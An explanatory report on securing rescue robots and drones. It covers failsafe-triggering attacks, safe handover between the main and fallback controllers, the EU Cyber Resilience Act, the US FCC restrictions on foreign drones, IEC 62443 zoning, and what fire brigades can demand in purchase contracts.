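An attacker who can't take over a robot may trigger its failsafe instead. *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (2017) warns that a failsafe gives attackers another target. If a drone hovers whenever it loses its link, jamming keeps it in one place, where it is easier to shoot down or capture. If a military drone destroys itself when it detects capture, false sensor data could trigger this. Triggering a failsafe doesn't always take much skill. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) notes that many drones use standard radios on unlicensed frequencies, which are quite easy to disrupt.

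Graded responses make it less rewarding for an attacker to trigger the fallback. Suppose a jammer transmits for three seconds every five minutes, and the room to be searched is eight minutes into the building. A robot that turns back at once, and keeps going back after the signal returns, never reaches the room. If it waits five seconds before turning back, each burst ends before the wait does, and the robot loses about 1% of its time. A jammer that transmits constantly will outlast the wait, but the robot can then carry on with the search by itself while the crew looks for the transmitter, which is easier to find because it never goes silent. Waiting also carries a risk, since an attacker who is shifting the robot's position estimate at 0.6 metres per second can shift it another 3 metres in five seconds.

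Severe responses should also require evidence from two independent sources. As with requiring two cameras to agree, this reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. That trade-off is worth making before ending a mission, but a single alarm should be enough to slow the robot. Neither rule should delay the monitor when the robot is too close to a hole or a person.

The second source has to be something other than the satellite receiver. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) examined about 158,000 observations from a flying robot and 69,000 from ground robots, recorded with and without false satellite signals. Signal strength, timing and similar features helped reveal the false signals, but stealthier attacks looked more like normal operation. A lidar map or a measured distance to another robot would add evidence that false satellite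 signals do not affect, so an attacker who wants to end the mission would have to fake both the satellite signal and that evidence.

### Giving control back

Returning control to the main controller also needs care. If the monitor does this as soon as the hole is 1.9 metres away, the main controller may drive towards it again, and the robot will jerk back and forth as the main and fallback controllers alternate. Under the standard, designers should prevent this. For example, the monitor could switch to the fallback controller at 1.9 metres but switch back only at 2.5 metres, after the main controller has generated safe commands for several seconds. The robot in the line-following study similarly used a pause of 0.6 seconds followed by 0.8 seconds of relaxed limits, which prevented repeated switching in almost all cases.

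After an ordinary fault, the robot can often resume by itself. PX4 continues the mission if a satellite positioning fault clears while the drone is still holding position, but it completes a return or landing that has already begun. An attacker can make a fault clear at any moment by pausing the attack. This matters little for a lost link, because the tablet has to authenticate again before the robot accepts a command. A doubtful position is harder to resolve, and the robot should check it against a known landmark before relying on satellite positioning again.

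After a suspected takeover, an all-clear message can't be trusted, because the intruder could have sent it. The main computer should restart from signed software and receive new keys, and a supervisor should approve the change with a credential that the fallback computer checks itself. The robot should also reload a map it saved before the trouble began. Sabouri notes that false landmarks in a stored map can mislead a robot long after the intruder has gone, and can spread to other robots that share the map.

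A robot deep in rubble may have no link over which anyone could approve its restart, so it has to stay in fallback until someone reaches it with a cable. Crews can plan for this by choosing waiting places that a firefighter can get to without crossing unsafe ground, and by deciding beforehand when to leave the robot behind.

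## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and US limits on foreign drones

A fire brigade can't add secure boot or separate keys to a robot it already owns, so it has the most influence over security when it buys one. Governments also limit what it can buy. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets rules for how manufacturers build and maintain connected products. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment, restricts new drones according to where they come from.

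### What the EU Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software that connects to a device or network. It also covers a manufacturer's cloud service if the product needs that service for one of its functions. The cloud coverage is relevant to attacks like UniBLEed, in which Unitree's servers gave out a robot's key.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report certain attacks. Most of their other duties, including those on design and updates, start on 11 December 2027.

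From then on, a manufacturer must assess a product's security risks before selling it, including risks to users' health and safety. Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) reproduces the basic rules. If the risk assessment shows that these apply, the manufacturer must sell the product without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. A manufacturer and a business customer may agree on other defaults for a tailor-made product, so a brigade ordering a customised robot should check the contract for this.

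The manufacturer must then handle flaws throughout a support period that reflects how long people will probably use the product. This period must last at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years. The manufacturer must also show buyers the month and year support ends and offer a contact point that does not rely only on automated replies. Mayoral-Vilches lists further duties, such as keeping a record of software components, testing regularly and fixing flaws without delay.

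If a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw, it has 24 hours to warn the responsible national security team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe incidents, such as a break-in that could put malicious code into robots, but the final report is due within a month of the second notice.

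The duty to report a flaw applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration on their own robot does not trigger the duty.

### Defence products and other exclusions

The Act excludes products developed or modified exclusively for defence or national security. It would normally cover a robot on general sale even if armies also buy it, but not a version made only for an army. A rescue service that takes over a surplus military robot may therefore get one that never had to meet the Act's requirements.

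The Act also excludes products certified under the EU's aviation safety regulation, as well as motor vehicles, medical devices and ship equipment that have their own EU rules. The aviation exclusion does not cover a small rescue drone without an aviation certificate. A robot that a public body builds or modifies only for its own use is not on the market, so the Act does not apply to it, and a brigade that builds one has to set its own security requirements.

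### The US rule and its exemptions

On 22 December 2025, the FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. New models on the list cannot get the radio approval they need before sale. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the ban covers drones that US companies make abroad. It does not apply to models approved before that date, and agencies can keep flying the drones they own.

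A notice from the FCC (2026), dated 21 July 2026, gives four exemptions:

- Drones and components on the Pentagon's Blue UAS list, which it has cleared for its own use, until 1 January 2028.
- Products that meet the "Buy American" standard, also until 1 January 2028.
- Products with a conditional approval, for as long as the manufacturer follows its plan to move production to the US and passes updated checks.
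- Toy drones.

An FCC fact sheet (2026) published the same day puts the "Buy American" threshold at 65% of component value. It also describes a proposal to ban sales of certain foreign drones on the Covered List, including those with thermal cameras, lidar or docking stations. The proposal would exempt federal agencies but not local fire brigades and police. These features are among those that local crews need most, to find people in the dark or to launch a drone before they arrive.

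The July list did not include ground robots, but by November the FCC had added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices", according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). Since 13 October, the FCC has also refused approval to some products with chips from named companies, wherever they were assembled. National Law Review's *FCC Exempts Drones, Robots and Inverters* reports that on 30 October the FCC exempted nine foreign-made devices, including robots. It describes the exemptions as an industrial-policy bargain because they depend partly on moving production to the US.

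### DJI's lawsuit and the cost of replacement

The Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone maker, is challenging the ban. DJI's *Petition for Review* (2026), filed with a federal appeals court in February, argues that the FCC exceeded its powers, skipped required procedures and violated the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment. In March, the FCC (2026) replied that the law gave it no choice.

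The court may not reach those arguments soon because an FCC bureau made the decision. *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* explains that a company must normally ask the full commission to review a bureau's decision before going to court. In April, DJI (2026) asked the court to put the case on hold if necessary, but not to dismiss it. DJI also gave the FCC a security assessment of two of its drone systems, according to a June letter from the agency (FCC, 2026). In November, the Pentagon opposed DJI's request for reconsideration (Cole, 2026), and the court does not appear to have ruled by then. Even if DJI defeats the general ban, a separate law restricts its products by name.

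Another DJI lawsuit concerns the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. On 14 August 2026, an appeals court ordered a judge to reconsider DJI's place on the list (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*). According to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*, the judge had not read the classified evidence behind one of the Pentagon's main claims. DJI stays on the list for now. Removing the company would not lift the FCC ban, because the list restricts the Pentagon's purchases.

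There is little evidence on what replacement would cost. More than 80% of US state and local police and emergency agencies with drone programmes use DJI drones, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *DJI wins key procedural victory in lawsuit over inclusion on Pentagon backlist* (Fan, 2026). One police department said US alternatives cost three to five times as much. Fan's article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and one department's prices may not be typical. Still, an agency that cannot afford replacements will probably keep its old drones for longer.

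### How the two rules would have handled known flaws

The table shows how each rule would apply to flaws and leaks that researchers have published, assuming the EU Act is fully in force, the manufacturer sells the product in the EU, and no exclusion applies.

| Case | EU Act | US rule |
|---|---|---|
| UniPwn: shared keys in Unitree robots | Bars sales with the known flaw and requires a fix without delay | Did not cover ground robots in 2025, but could now keep new models out |
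| UniBLEed: Unitree's cloud gave out robot keys | Covers the cloud service, but prevention depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment | Did not cover ground robots in August 2025, when the affected firmware was in use, but could now keep new models out |
| Vision 60: operator link without authentication | Requires protection against unauthorised access | Misses it if the company builds the robot in the US |
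| San Francisco: public link to police drone video | Safer default settings might have prevented it | Misses it, because the manufacturer is American |

The EU Act would probably have helped most after somebody reported a flaw. Unitree stopped answering the UniPwn researchers, and INCIBE's advisories give no fix for the Vision 60. Under the Act, authorities could demand evidence of conformity from either company, and a manufacturer that knows its product does not conform must correct, withdraw or recall it. The Act might not have prevented the flaws, because a manufacturer can overlook a shared key in its own risk assessment.

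Neither rule would necessarily have exposed the flaws sooner. Researchers found them, and there is no public evidence that criminals had used them, so the EU's 24-hour deadline would not have applied. The US rule does not require a security test of every robot made in the US.

The origin rule addresses one danger that product tests can miss. A government could force a manufacturer to sign a malicious update, and robots would accept it because the signature is genuine. Moving production to another country would reduce this risk only if the government could no longer compel the people who control the updates. The EU Act allows member states to impose similar restrictions by limiting suppliers for non-technical reasons.

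A ban can also make equipment that people already own less secure if it hinders repairs. Mondaq's *Industry Seeks Narrower Proposed FCC Equipment Authorization and Covered List Rules* reports that a solar industry association wants permanent permission for software and firmware updates to restricted equipment. A brigade with an older foreign drone needs the same permission, because without updates, known flaws would remain in a drone it can still legally fly.

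### Dividing the robot into zones

A brigade may buy a robot, tablet and relay drone that each meet the Cyber Resilience Act and still connect them insecurely. Designers can plan the whole system using IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control systems. They group equipment with similar security needs into zones, then define every permitted connection between zones, called a conduit.

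Each zone and conduit gets a target security level. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse and level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple methods. Level 3 assumes attackers who know this kind of system, and level 4 assumes that they also have extensive resources. For the example robot, a reasonable plan would be:

| Zone | Equipment | Target level | Permitted traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Tablet | 2 | Authenticated commands out, video and status in |
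| Relay | Drone and its radios | 2 | Encrypted messages that the drone can't alter undetected |
| Main computer | Camera, lidar, person detector, planner | 2 | Search requests in, routes, sensor data and video out |
| Motion and safety | Motion controller, motor driver, fallback controller | 3 | Routes, sensor data and authenticated stop commands in, track movement out |
| Supplier | Update servers | 3 | Signed updates out, only while the robot is at the station |

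Five zones could have ten direct connections between them, but this plan needs only five. The tablet connects to the relay, the relay to the main computer, and the main computer to the motion zone. The relay also has a direct conduit to the motion zone for stop commands only, so an intruder on the main computer can't block them. The supplier connects only to the main computer.

This exercise would have put the MiR-100 transport robot's Wi-Fi hotspot and safety controller in separate zones and required its designers to justify any path between them. It would also have identified the Vision 60's open ports as unauthenticated conduits. Zones do not stop false information that arrives through a permitted conduit, such as a route based on a misleading sign.

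The standards come from factories and power plants, where the layout rarely changes, so a brigade should set up a guest zone in advance for sensors that other agencies bring.

### Do AI attackers make certification obsolete?

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, July 2026) argues that AI attackers will make certification under the EU Cyber Resilience Act outdated almost as soon as a product goes on sale. It says the Act relies on four assumptions: finding flaws takes scarce human skill, manufacturers can know a product's exploitable flaws when it goes on sale, attacks are rare enough to notice, and flaws can be fixed as fast as they are found.

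He thinks the Act can cope with more flaws because it lets manufacturers repair the most dangerous ones first. He thinks the other three assumptions fail because an AI agent can find a new flaw in an unchanged product the week after its assessment. The Act requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification of the product, and a more capable attacker does not count as one.

He cites a collection of 3,549 flaws paired with known exploits, in which the median time from disclosure to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. The collection leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, so the median does not describe a typical robot flaw. The 2025 figure may also be too low, because a flaw disclosed that year could not yet be in the data if its exploit takes two years to appear. He also cites a result showing that AI agents still had limits in 2024. A GPT-4 agent exploited 87%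 of 15 known flaws when it had their descriptions, but only 7% without them.

Mayoral-Vilches proposes that an AI agent should continuously test and defend each certified product. He has a commercial interest in this conclusion because his company sells such an agent, the one used in the paper's robot tests. He acknowledges that attackers could target the agent itself and that continuous defence would cost manufacturers money.

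Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, the formal assessment happens before sale, but the manufacturer's legal duties continue afterward. The manufacturer must keep its risk assessment up to date and handle flaws throughout the support period. It must also ensure that later units of the same model conform to the Act. Even so, a buyer can't tell from the certificate whether someone has recently found a serious flaw.

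Faster repairs by the manufacturer also help less than they seem to if the brigade installs them late. If flaws become public at random times, the average exposure after disclosure is roughly:

exposure = time to produce a fix + half the time between installations

If a fix takes 14 days and the brigade installs updates every 90 days, the robot is exposed for 59 days. If an AI agent cuts the repair time to one day, exposure falls to 46 days. Keeping the 14-day repair but installing updates every 30 days cuts exposure to 29 days, and a brigade can make that change without buying an AI defender.

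### What to demand in a contract

The EU Act allows buyers to set stricter requirements than the law, and a US brigade can put the same terms in its contracts.

The first is a software parts list, which names the components in the robot's software and their versions. When someone publishes a flaw in a common Bluetooth library, the brigade can check whether its robots use that library. The Act lets authorities request this list, but a buyer should have the contract require access to it and a new list after every update. The FCC has proposed similar lists for hardware and software, and Mondaq reports that many manufacturers object to requiring them for all devices. A parts list would not have revealed the memory error in UniBLEed, because the error was in Unitree's own code.

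The support period should last as long as the brigade expects to use the robot. If that is ten years, five years of support would leave it without security updates for half its life. The contract should set deadlines for fixing serious flaws and allow the brigade to install signed updates from a USB stick. The contract should also cover bankruptcy, because the Act requires a manufacturer that closes down to warn users but not to keep supporting them. An independent company could hold the source code and release it if support ends.

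The brigade can ask a tester to confirm that each robot has unique keys, since a written promise is not enough. The tester takes the credentials from one robot and tries them on a second, both directly and through the manufacturer's cloud. The second robot should reject them. The contract should also require a way to replace the keys after a robot or tablet goes missing.

The robot should work without the cloud, including when the crew pairs a spare tablet. The brigade can test this before accepting the robot by disconnecting the internet and running a complete search exercise, from switching on to saving the video. The test also shows whether the robot depends on a server that could fail or whose operator could go out of business. Without the cloud, the brigade would lose some conveniences, such as cancelling a stolen tablet's access remotely, and would need a way to cancel it locally.

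Independent testing should cover the robot, tablet app, radios and cloud service. The buyer should choose the tester, see the full report and have the right to a new test after major updates. DJI's security assessment may be sound, but it covered two systems and can't show how its other models behave. Testing is expensive for a small brigade, so several could share the cost. If a test costs $60,000, 20 brigades buying the same model would pay $3,000 each, and the manufacturer would have 20 customers waiting for it to fix any flaws.
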